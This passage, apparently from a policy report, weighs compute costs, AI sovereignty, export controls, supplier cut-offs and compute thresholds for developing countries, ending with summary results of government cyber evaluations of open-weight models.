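| Staff | $2,000 | One engineer per 100 chips, at $50,000 a year |
| Total | $54,650 | |

A budget of $3 billion would buy 96,000 H100s if all of it went to chips. It would buy about 55,000 if it also had to cover the building, power and staff, which take over 40 percent of the budget. If electricity cost 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would buy about 48,000.

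The UN's group of 92 vulnerable countries consists of the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. An equal split would give each about 600 chips. At full speed, 600 chips would in theory take 20 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. That is plenty for adapting an open model to a national language and testing it, but much too little for frontier training.

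The fund would not spend all its money on chips, since it also has to pay for training, data and national strategies. The UN recommends that the poorest countries combine a small amount of local compute with cloud services. At the prices in the table, the 570 chips needed to meet the African demand that Gitau measured would cost about $31 million over four years, or one percent of the fund.

Finding engineers may be harder than finding the money for machines. The budget covers only six engineers for a 600-chip centre, and six people could hardly keep it running day and night. Doubling their number would add less than 4 percent to the cost, but qualified people would be hard to find in a country where almost nobody has done such work. The chips would also be out of date within a few years, and somebody would have to pay to replace them.

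Nobody has yet promised the $3 billion. The Bridgetown declaration contains no firm financial commitments and names no donors, as the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung pointed out. The UN's suggestions for raising money are all voluntary. One is for large technology platforms to donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. Unitaid, a global health agency, took almost twenty years to raise more than $2.5 billion from a charge on airline tickets.

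Health funding offers a more hopeful precedent. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, releasing money as countries meet agreed targets. Donors could see how many people their money helped treat. AI capacity is harder to measure, and a cautious treasury will want to know what its money would buy.

### What BRICS and China offer

The BRICS governments, which include China, India, Brazil and South Africa, met in New Delhi in September 2026. In their New Delhi Declaration, they called for wider access to AI resources, stronger safeguards and a larger role for developing countries in governing AI, according to a commentary on ITWeb, a South African technology news site. They also promised to carry out the AI governance statement they had adopted at their previous summit. Most of the dangers they listed were familiar, such as cybercrime,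 disinformation and failures to protect data.

President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa made a more specific proposal at the summit, for an international mechanism through which BRICS would have scientists independently evaluate AI. The UN panel reviews other people's research, so a body with its own testers would add to that work. Because China is a BRICS member, the body might also get access to Chinese models, but American companies would have much less reason to submit theirs. It would also have to show that it could publish a damaging result about a Chinese company, which would be difficult if China funded much of its budget.

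China has gone further by founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 and launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, about 15 percent of the UN's membership, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Signing does not itself bring a country chips, and the organisation was only two months old when Mills wrote, so the number of members is not yet evidence that it delivers access to AI. A finance minister thinking of joining would want to know who votes, who pays, what equipment members receive and whether they can leave without losing it.

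The launch came in the same month as the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China offered developing countries a package of training and infrastructure and sought more influence over global rules, according to *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026). Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the conference that Mongolia was ready to work with China and that countries need to seize the opportunities of AI before they regulate it. That is a plain statement of the access-first position, and it is hard to reconcile with Guterres's wish to build testing and safeguards from the start.

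*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, makes the fullest case against export controls. It argues that controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. It blames a "zero-sum game mindset" for making states less willing to cooperate on safety, and proposes a framework centred on the UN. Its co-leads came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge, but Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE also contributed, and Chinese technology companies have an interest in ending American controls.

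### What access first leaves unrestrained

None of these efforts would make an American or Chinese company train a smaller model or delay its release by a month. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and the UN expected Chinese experts to attend, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either government had committed to anything. Gill and a co-author, Renata Dwan, have themselves noted that neither country backed earlier central safety initiatives. The Norwegian and Finnish call for control of frontier AI has grown to 32 states, but the absence of the states that have not joined matters more than this growth.

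Supporters can say that access was never meant to restrain the great powers, and that poor countries should not go without AI because the arms race is unsolved. Building AI capacity in those countries may also help with restraint later. Any treaty with inspections needs inspectors whom both sides trust, and today most of the people able to judge a frontier model work in a few countries. Ethiopian or Brazilian scientists with a few hundred chips and some years of experience testing models could do some of the inspections. However, this would take years, and people like Amodei think the danger may be months away.

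The UN also kept military AI off the agenda in Bridgetown, although Guterres told the summit that two countries and a few companies have the capacity to turn AI into weapons, and repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Leaving it out probably made it easier for Washington and Beijing to attend. Governments have separate talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, but shortly before the summit they extended them only to 2028. A country could therefore gain everything promised in Bridgetown and be no safer from the military race.

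Giving access freely could also waste the bargaining power that conditional access depends on. This objection is weak for the amounts in the UN proposal. Six hundred chips are too few to change a government's mind about a treaty, and withholding them would mostly hurt the country's researchers. The objection is stronger when a country wants thousands of chips, as Indonesia would for a national service, because a supplier that has already sold them has less to offer in return for safeguards.

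Some critics, including McNeil (2026) in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, think the UN's approach would help the dominant companies. One of the 2025 financing proposals gives this view some support, since it has companies provide computing credits or training cheaply in exchange for access to new markets and talent. A regional pool full of Nvidia chips, with American software and free credits that run out after two years, could leave its members as dependent as before. Paying in cash would help, because the pool could then choose its supplier. Using open models would also help, because nobody can withdraw them.

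Chinese offers carry a similar danger. A country that gets its network, cloud and models from Chinese firms may find it hard to switch suppliers, and some earlier Chinese projects abroad included surveillance systems. Defenders reply that American supply is no less political, as foreign users of Anthropic's models learned in June 2026, and that a second supplier gives a small country an alternative.

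Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai recommend a multilateral source of finance for building capacity, and clauses against lock-in in cooperation agreements, which could apply to any supplier. A contract could, for example, require that a data centre run software from several vendors and that the customer be able to take its data elsewhere. The researchers doubt that developing countries will soon form a bloc able to insist on such terms, because these countries' needs and dependencies differ too much. They expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as the price of computing power or data in local languages.

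Even if China offers good terms, a country that accepts its hardware to fill a gap may find it harder to buy American chips later. The United States cited Huawei's cloud business when it put Brazil under tighter chip controls.

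## The case for national and regional capacity

Whether a country gets its AI from the UN's proposed fund, an American exporter or a Chinese one, someone abroad can change the terms later. Supporters of national and regional capacity argue that this makes the country dependent, and that every country needs some AI that keeps working if a foreign company or government cuts off access. President Macron told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that every region should develop its own computing power and language models and be able to scrutinise the systems it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", The Straits Times' *At UN,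 developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reported.

The argument doesn't assume that suppliers are hostile. A tax office or hospital that has rebuilt its work around a chatbot may have to close its counters if it loses access for a week. Anthony (2025), in *On the Path to AI Sovereignty, AI Agency Offers a Shortcut*, asked what happens to health care, benefit payments or electricity grids when a foreign cloud provider cuts off access.

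### Two cut-offs

In July 2025 Microsoft stopped serving Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company with about 8 percent of the country's refining capacity and 7 percent of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. The European Union had just imposed sanctions on Nayara, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of it. Nayara said it could not access its own data despite "fully paid-up licences", according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025).

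Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension. It sued in Delhi and meanwhile used an Indian company, Rediff, for email and messaging, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The court issued notice on a Monday, and Microsoft restored the service two days later, before the hearing, WorldECR (2025) reported. It is hard to say how much harm the loss of software did. The refinery was already cutting output because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and storage was running out, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

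The American order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, affected far more customers, because the company disabled both for everyone, though its other models kept working. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees and did not explain the security concern in detail, though Anthropic believed that it involved a way around Fable's safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later, after letting a few approved organisations use Mythos again, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

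Nayara had a contract, access to Indian courts and a supplier that does business in India. A Kenyan hospital using Fable would have had little hope of a similar remedy, because Anthropic was obeying its own government. Both interruptions ended within three weeks, and suppliers want their customers back, but neither customer could have known on the first day how long theirs would last.

### What "AI sovereignty" means

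Governments use the phrase for at least three different aims, which differ enormously in cost.

The most ambitious form of national AI capacity is to own the whole chain, from chips to trained staff. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, calls this "strong" sovereignty, as opposed to a "weak" kind that leaves some parts to trusted allies. Even the leading AI powers don't fully have strong sovereignty. The United States, for example, depends on Taiwanese factories.

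A more modest aim is to control only the parts whose loss would do the most harm. Singapore found that commercial language models worked better for English speakers than for speakers of South-East Asian languages, so it paid for its own data and training expertise. But it accepted training the model in data centres abroad.

The cheapest aim is the ability to choose and change suppliers, which Anthony and others call "AI agency". A country with agency may own very little, but it knows what it would do if a supplier left. In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) define sovereignty itself in this way, as the ability to make deliberate choices in an interdependent system. They add that refusing the best foreign systems can also weaken a state, because its rivals will use them.

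Suppose a tax office uses an American model to answer questions from the public. Full ownership would mean replacing the model, the computers and the chips with domestic ones. Control of critical parts might mean keeping tax records and a spare model on government machines. Agency might only require a tested second supplier and the right to move the office's data to it. Companies have an interest in blurring these distinctions. Song and colleagues warn of "sovereignty as a service", in which a foreign company sells a local cloud or hardware bundle that looks independent but makes the customer more dependent.

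### What control would take at each layer

China has spent heavily to match the chip supply chain around the United States, but its own still lacked that chain's scale and maturity in January 2026, according to Song and colleagues. If China has not managed it, Indonesia or Nigeria won't soon. Other countries can still own chips instead of renting them, which usually protects their access to the machines they already have but not to their next order.

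**Data centres.** Only 32 countries host data centres built for AI, according to Song and colleagues. Hosting one doesn't give a government control of it, since a foreign owner can still refuse a customer. Nageswaran and Poojari, in *Let's welcome data centres—but on the right terms*, cite an estimate that computing hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus and lasts about six years. Replacing the hardware on a $1 billion campus would therefore cost around $110 million a year. India or Brazil could pay that, but few low-income countries could. However, Nageswaran and Poojari point out that the work that has to stay at home, such as government records and payments, needs far less capacity than the giant centres governments are trying to attract would provide.

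**Power.** A large data centre needs its own power supply or a strong grid, and needs it quickly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre finances and found that the time it takes to get power matters more to investors than energy prices or tax breaks. In November 2026 Jamaica's government approved a memorandum with foreign investors to explore AI infrastructure. Under its terms, the project must not draw on the national grid or put more pressure on water supplies (Jamaica Gleaner, *AI MONEY TRAIN*, 2026). These terms protect households, but investors who build both the power station and the data centre would control both. A government centre with a hundred chips draws about 140 kilowatts, so it is much easier to power.

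Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, reportedly cost more than $100 million (Vota, 2025, *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap*). Singapore has put over $50 million into its regional language model. Taiwan started a similar project with about $7.4 million, though wide use may require billions. Larger middle-income countries can therefore afford their own model for particular languages or tasks, and almost any country can adapt an existing one.

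**Data** is the layer that poor countries can most easily afford to control, because they already have much of it. They would need laws on who may copy it and people to collect and label it. India's Bhashini, a public translation service, handles more than 300 million translations a month in 35 languages and lets a farmer in Punjab ask for a subsidy by voice, according to The National's *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026). Jamaican minister Andrew Wheatley called the Caribbean's data an "intrinsic asset", according to Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026). But a government can use its data to bargain with each company only once, because a company that has copied the data no longer needs to ask for it.

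A country without engineers controls its machines only in name. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (Vota, 2026) reports that the International Monetary Fund's index of readiness for AI gives rich countries an average score of 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. A survey of 15 African countries found that 9 percent of people aged 15 to 24 had basic computer skills. A national AI industry looks remote on these figures, but a small public centre needs a few dozen good people, and even a poor country may be able to train and keep that many if it pays them properly.

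### How much is enough for a fallback

Song and colleagues think that countries need some domestic computing for critical services but that governments often exaggerate how much they need. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a country of 20 million people wants to keep its public chatbots and translation running if foreign suppliers leave. It expects 2 million requests a day, each with a 1,000-token answer.

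That is 2 billion tokens a day, or about 23,000 a second on average. If the busiest hour is three times the average, the system must produce about 70,000 a second. If a server with eight H100s can produce 10,000 tokens a second with a mid-sized open model, seven servers would be enough, and 14 servers, with 112 chips in total, would leave a full set in reserve.

At the $54,650 per chip estimated earlier for purchase, building, power and staff over four years, the fallback would cost about $6 million, or 31 cents per person. Staff would cost more per chip at such a small centre than this estimate assumes, but even at five times the estimate, the total would be about $30 million. The fallback would not match the best American models and would be too small for AI agents that run all day, but it would let pensions offices keep answering questions.

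### What governments are spending

India's national programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of $1.25 billion, less than a dollar per person. At the costs above, the whole budget could still buy about 23,000 H100s and run them for four years. In theory, these could perform 10²⁶ operations in 51 days, which is enough for serious training of Indian models and a hundred times the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft ban.

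At the same costs and five reais to the dollar, the R$1 billion that Brazil's scientific computing laboratory plans to spend would pay for about 3,700 H100s. The programme could protect the country from a sudden cut-off, but expansion would still depend on Washington's decisions, because the purchase needs an American licence.

In March 2025, the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa announced that he would build Africa's first "AI factory", a data centre full of AI chips, by the end of June. An African supplier could give governments another choice, especially if several countries bought from it. But the project is private, so a ministry that wanted guaranteed computing time in an emergency would need that in its contract.

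Even in rich countries, public computing capacity can be much smaller than private capacity. Vota (2025) notes that an upgrade to France's public supercomputer Jean Zay added 1,456 H100s, while Microsoft planned to install 25,000 advanced chips in its own French data centres. A government that measures its success by its share of national capacity will be disappointed, so it makes more sense to ask which services would keep running if a company such as Microsoft left.

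Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment, found that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise, leaving a large gap between countries' ambitions and their ability to carry them out.

### Cheaper routes

To adapt an open-weight model, a team downloads the weights and collects examples of the work it wants done, such as questions to a tax office with correct answers in Yoruba. It then trains the model a little further on those examples, often changing only a small set of added parameters, and tests it on new questions. The team can run the adapted model on any suitable machine. Much of the cost is in preparing and checking the examples, which local people can be paid to do.

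Nobody can recall a model's weights once a country has downloaded them, though published weights also help criminals and rival armies. The country still depends on others for chips and for better models later. If Alibaba and Meta stopped publishing their models, it would keep what it had but slowly fall behind. An adapted model can also keep errors and cultural assumptions from its original training, and a small team may not find them.

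The other cheap route is to buy from several suppliers. Financial Express' *AI leadership remains concentrated in THESE countries, says World Bank* reports that the World Bank advises this so that countries can switch without rebuilding their systems. A ministry would put its own software between its staff and the models, and keep its records and instructions in formats that any supplier can read. It would send perhaps a tenth of its requests to the second supplier every day, because an unused backup often fails when it is needed. Its contracts would also need the notice periods and exit rights discussed earlier.

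Buying from several suppliers protects well against one company's price rise or bankruptcy, but less well against government restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, while Anthropic's newest models were offline, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Two American suppliers could therefore become unavailable in the same month for the same reason. Adding a Chinese supplier reduces this risk, but the customer must then follow two sets of rules.

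| What the tax office uses | If Washington cuts off foreign users | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One closed American model | The service stops | One company and its government |
| Closed models from two American companies | The service may stop, or continue on the second model | The US government |
| An open model on a foreign company's computers | The service stops until staff move the model elsewhere | Finding another host |
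| An open model on the country's own chips | The service continues | New chips, later models and local engineers |

A country could use all of these at once, with the best foreign model for difficult work and a weaker one at home for emergencies. The Stanford memo expects many governments to combine assured foreign access with domestic capacity. It also suggests that a fallback could deter a cut-off, presumably because the threat is less serious to a country that has a substitute.

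### A switch for the buyer

Nayara wanted a supplier to keep its service running, but Mia Mottley's call at Bridgetown for buyers to have an off-switch came from nearly the opposite concern. A buyer may need to stop a service, for instance because an update has made a benefits system reject valid claims. Mottley also wanted countries to develop AI locally to protect their sovereignty, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*.

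A ministry can stop using a chatbot by no longer sending it questions. An AI agent that works inside government systems is harder to stop, because it may hold passwords, run on the supplier's computers and have started tasks that continue without it. To shut an agent down reliably, a ministry has to issue the passwords itself, make them expire quickly, and record every action so that staff can undo any damage. The contract should require the supplier to stop remote processes and delete copied data, though the ministry may be unable to check that the data has been deleted.

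A government also needs a way to do the work without the AI system. If clerks have forgotten how to assess a claim, no minister will dare to switch the system off, so an occasional day without it would be a better test than a clause in a contract. None of this requires many chips. These measures don't protect against an attacker's AI or an accident in a foreign laboratory, but they could restrain suppliers indirectly, because a company whose customers can leave overnight has a commercial reason to test its updates.

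A small country may not get such terms alone. Governments in low- and middle-income countries spend about 13 percent of national income, or $5.4 trillion a year, on public purchases, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. AI's share is small but will probably grow. Anthony suggests that neighbours negotiate together, and Wheatley argued likewise that one position from the Caribbean Community would carry more weight than 15 separate ones. Joint buying should be easier than joint ownership of, for example, regional pools of chips, because governments need to agree only on the contract.

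### Can poorer countries afford it?

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues against ambitious programmes on fiscal grounds. Public debt is already high in much of the developing world, so governments have little room for costly AI industrial policies, and they often measure the full cost badly. For example, a tax holiday or cheap electricity may never appear as spending in a budget. The paper argues that governments would do better to improve governance and help businesses use existing AI productively.

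The investment boom may also make borrowing more expensive. *The perverse effects of the AI investment boom* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised $194 billion through bonds in the first half of 2026, against about $108 billion in all of 2025. These companies compete with governments for money from pension funds and insurers. Vota (2025) argues that perhaps a tenth of AI uses, such as military ones, need national control, and that global models adapted to local conditions are better for the rest. That share is a guess, but the argument for giving those uses priority doesn't depend on it.

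Supporters reply that development banks should pay. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* argues that the World Bank and the IMF should treat AI infrastructure as they would ports and roads. However, roads last for decades and chips only about six years, so a twenty-year loan for chips would run about three times as long as the chips themselves. Grants or short loans would suit chips better.

A stronger reply is that the fiscal argument applies to some kinds of sovereignty much more than others. It is a strong argument against subsidising a giant data centre for a foreign tenant, or against a poor country training a large model for prestige. It is a weak argument against a fallback system costing a few million dollars, a public collection of speech recordings or a better contract. These measures also help with adoption, which the critics want, because an official may be more willing to put AI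 into a hospital if it won't suddenly become unavailable.

### Does sovereignty feed the race?

Frazier objects that treating AI as a matter of national security fuels the race. A government that does this sends money through approved institutions with close ties to the armed forces, so weapons and intelligence get more attention than health care or climate research. Other countries become defensive in response, cooperation shrinks, and they end up in the race they all feared. Talent and money also leave open-source projects, which smaller countries need most.

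This is a plausible account of how large states behave, and Frazier's main examples are the United States, China and France. It does not fit a tax office with 112 chips well. Frazier objects to strong sovereignty, which most developing countries cannot afford anyway. Frazier also describes the Diffusion Rule as a reason for other countries to distrust American supply, which suggests that dependable access would reduce the demand for sovereignty more than warnings about its dangers would.

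The reply is weaker for India, Brazil and other states with real industrial and military ambitions. A national chip cluster can serve both a health ministry and an army, and a government that bought one for "sovereignty" has not promised to keep it civilian. Frazier proposes that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, such as 5 percent, into independent endowments for public-interest AI. Governments could do this without a treaty, and it would protect some civilian work, but the other 95 percent would still go to the armed forces.

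National capacity may also make it harder to win support for agreed limits. The Stanford memo found that debates about sovereignty rarely concern shared catastrophic risks, which many governments consider remote. When Washington cut off Fable, people abroad mainly talked about an American "kill switch", even though the incident also raised the question of dangerous abilities. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to pace frontier AI in September 2026 but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

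Pakistan might worry about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. A centre with 112 chips would be seven times the size at which registration becomes compulsory. It could keep running its existing models, but inspectors could have its machines switched off if they could not verify what the machines were doing. A country that had bought the machines so that foreigners could not cut off its AI would again face that risk, though under written rules.

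## Does wider access to AI feed the race?

Selling chips to Indonesia, or publishing a model that anyone in Ghana can download, might speed up the race in three ways. A rival could obtain the chips or rent time on them. Companies that are behind could use published models to catch up. Governments that build national computing centres could become competitors themselves. Wider access could also give criminals and hostile states capable models, which is dangerous even if nobody's position in the race changes. People who oppose wider access often make all four claims together, but some of the claims have much better evidence than others.

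### Chips that reach a rival

There is good reason to think that computing power reaches China through third countries, probably more through renting than through smuggling. As the United States tightened its controls, demand for the best American chips fell in China and rose in Southeast Asia, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review commentary. The commentary assumes that some smuggling took place too, but a company that could rent the chips, apparently legally, had little need to smuggle them. Import figures record only where the chips went, so we can't use them to work out what share of the computing served Chinese companies.

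The November 2026 rule limits such renting abroad but does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company might still rent in Virginia the computing power it can no longer rent in Johor. American officials can monitor a data centre in Virginia more easily, which may justify the difference. But closing the Southeast Asian route will not end renting by Chinese companies.

African researchers use so few GPUs for local-language models that a rival who obtained all of them would gain very little. The UN's proposed fund could pose a greater risk, because $3 billion could pay for about 55,000 H100s. If these were all in one place, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two months at 40 percent of their top speed. But a smuggler would have to collect them from dozens of governments, each with about 600. The serious risk of diversion is in large commercial data centres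 that rent to foreign customers.

### What 750 chips can train

A national or regional pool might well hold about 750 H100s, which is also roughly the American licence limit for computing rented to Chinese companies. Each H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose they reach 40 percent of that speed:

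750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the pool would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations a year. It would need about a year for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶. By then the chips would be out of date.

The table applies the same arithmetic to five existing models. The training figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scores come from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

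| Model | Estimated training operations | Time on 750 H100s | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (China, December 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 5 months | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China, January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 7 months | 148 |
| GPT-4 (US, March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2 years | 126 |
| Grok 4 (US, July 2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 53 years | 147 |
| GPT-5 (US, August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 7 years | 150 |

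Epoch AI marks its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and none of the figures includes the computing used for experiments before the training run. Even so, the differences are large. Kimi K2.5 came out five months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well with less than a tenth of the computing. Grok 4 used over a hundred times as much as DeepSeek-V3.2 for nearly the same score.

A pool of 750 chips therefore can't reach the frontier through computing power alone. If its owners had the data and the engineers, they could complete a training run as large as a strong Chinese open model's in five to seven months, but they would have little reason to, since they can download the finished model for free.

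### Rules that count computing power

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, welcomed the idea but set out several drawbacks (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家 2026, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*).

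Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that some of these models advanced the frontier and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. A law or treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, like Belfield's proposal for an international agency, would miss most of the Claude models of 2026. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has advised governments to regulate large developers' models starting at 10²⁵ operations.

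On the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶. If they did, the old threshold might still catch the most capable models. In the same discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the news bad for any international agreement that depends on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous too.

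That worry has some basis. About 8,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year at 40 percent use. At the $54,650 per chip estimated earlier, they would cost about $440 million over four years, including the building, power and staff. Many governments and companies could afford that. They would still lack Anthropic's methods, but methods spread more easily than chips.

Lowering the threshold has a downside for developing countries. The 5,000 H100s that Indonesia might buy would pass 10²⁵ operations in two months, and a pool of 750 would pass it in about a year. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft ban, which sets a ceiling of 10²⁴, that pool would have to stop in under six weeks. Anthropic's version would probably spare both, since it applies only to large developers. A treaty based on computing alone would not spare them, so it should also consider the size of the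 developer and what the model can do.

A low ceiling would not stop progress either. Finke assumes that models would keep improving under a cap on training compute, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Small research projects are also hard to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites research that found about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A pool of 750 chips could run more than 90 such experiments at once. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at full scale, where testing takes far more chips.

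The computing that a company uses for research may therefore be a better thing to limit than the computing in any one training run. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, estimated that AI itself caused 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, once the extra computing that Anthropic would have given its researchers is taken into account. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to

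(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, a developer with as much labour as the leader but a hundredth of its research compute would progress at about an eighth of the leader's speed. The exponents are rough, but a limit on research compute would heavily constrain the racing companies while hardly affecting a university with 64 chips.

Pretraining loss would be a poor substitute. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a version of Epoch's index, because o3 had much more of the later training that rewards a model for solving problems. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit based on loss would have blocked it before blocking the more capable o3. Kaplan prefers to combine several checks, including tests of finished models, measures of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors inside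 the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one. None of these would burden a country that only runs or adapts existing models.

### Do open models let followers catch up?

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model that led its index in that period was American. But Stanford's index sometimes showed Chinese models in the lead, so the comparison depends heavily on which tests are used.

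DeepSeek V4 roughly matched the best American models on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it about eight months behind on tests that the centre had committed to in advance, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Estimates for open-weight models, the strongest of which are mostly Chinese, vary in the same way. Epoch AI found that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 sets of tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Followers have kept up, but there is little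 sign that open models are about to help them overtake the leaders.

When a ministry in Accra downloads Alibaba's Qwen, China gains no new ability. Publishing a model's weights does help other companies that are behind, since they can build on them. It also wins users for the publisher and puts pressure on American companies, which may respond by moving faster. Companies that are behind can also learn from closed models through distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers. This requires access to the stronger model but no chips from a third country.

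Open models may also ease competition. The Stanford FSI memo suggests that if they remain good enough for most purposes, many countries will have less at stake in who leads. If a few companies pulled far ahead, everyone else would depend on them, and Washington would gain much influence.

It's hard to say how much a smaller US lead over China would change American policy. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it felt able to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead is ever large enough, withholding open models from poorer countries would hurt them a lot without producing any restraint.

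### Would national programmes add racers?

India comes closest to fitting this claim. Its national AI budget could buy 23,000 H100s, which at 40 percent use would perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. India could therefore afford a training run larger than those behind most Claude models of 2026. Brazil's scientific computing laboratory could buy 3,700 H100s, which would take a little over two years to do the same.

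To become a serious competitor, a country with enough chips for one training run would also need computing power for thousands of experiments and people who know which ones to try. Scher estimates that the researchers who matter to frontier development number in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. According to Stanford FSI, most national efforts aim at cheaper models that handle local languages well.

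The shortage of experts may not last. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any international agreement takes effect. A government with 20,000 chips and a published model that could do such research would need far fewer experts than it does today. For the next year or two, new national programmes probably won't add another frontier developer. India's neighbours might still react to a large cluster long before it produced anything remarkable, but an installation as small as a tax office's 112 chips should not worry anyone.

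### Attackers with open models

The evidence on misuse is stronger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the gap may not be closing steadily.

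The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it on a network that takes 32 steps to attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It also failed in all 41 attempts to turn a software flaw into full control of a target, while the best models succeeded in about 20. But K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten tries. The network had no active defenders, and many government systems in poor countries probably have none either.

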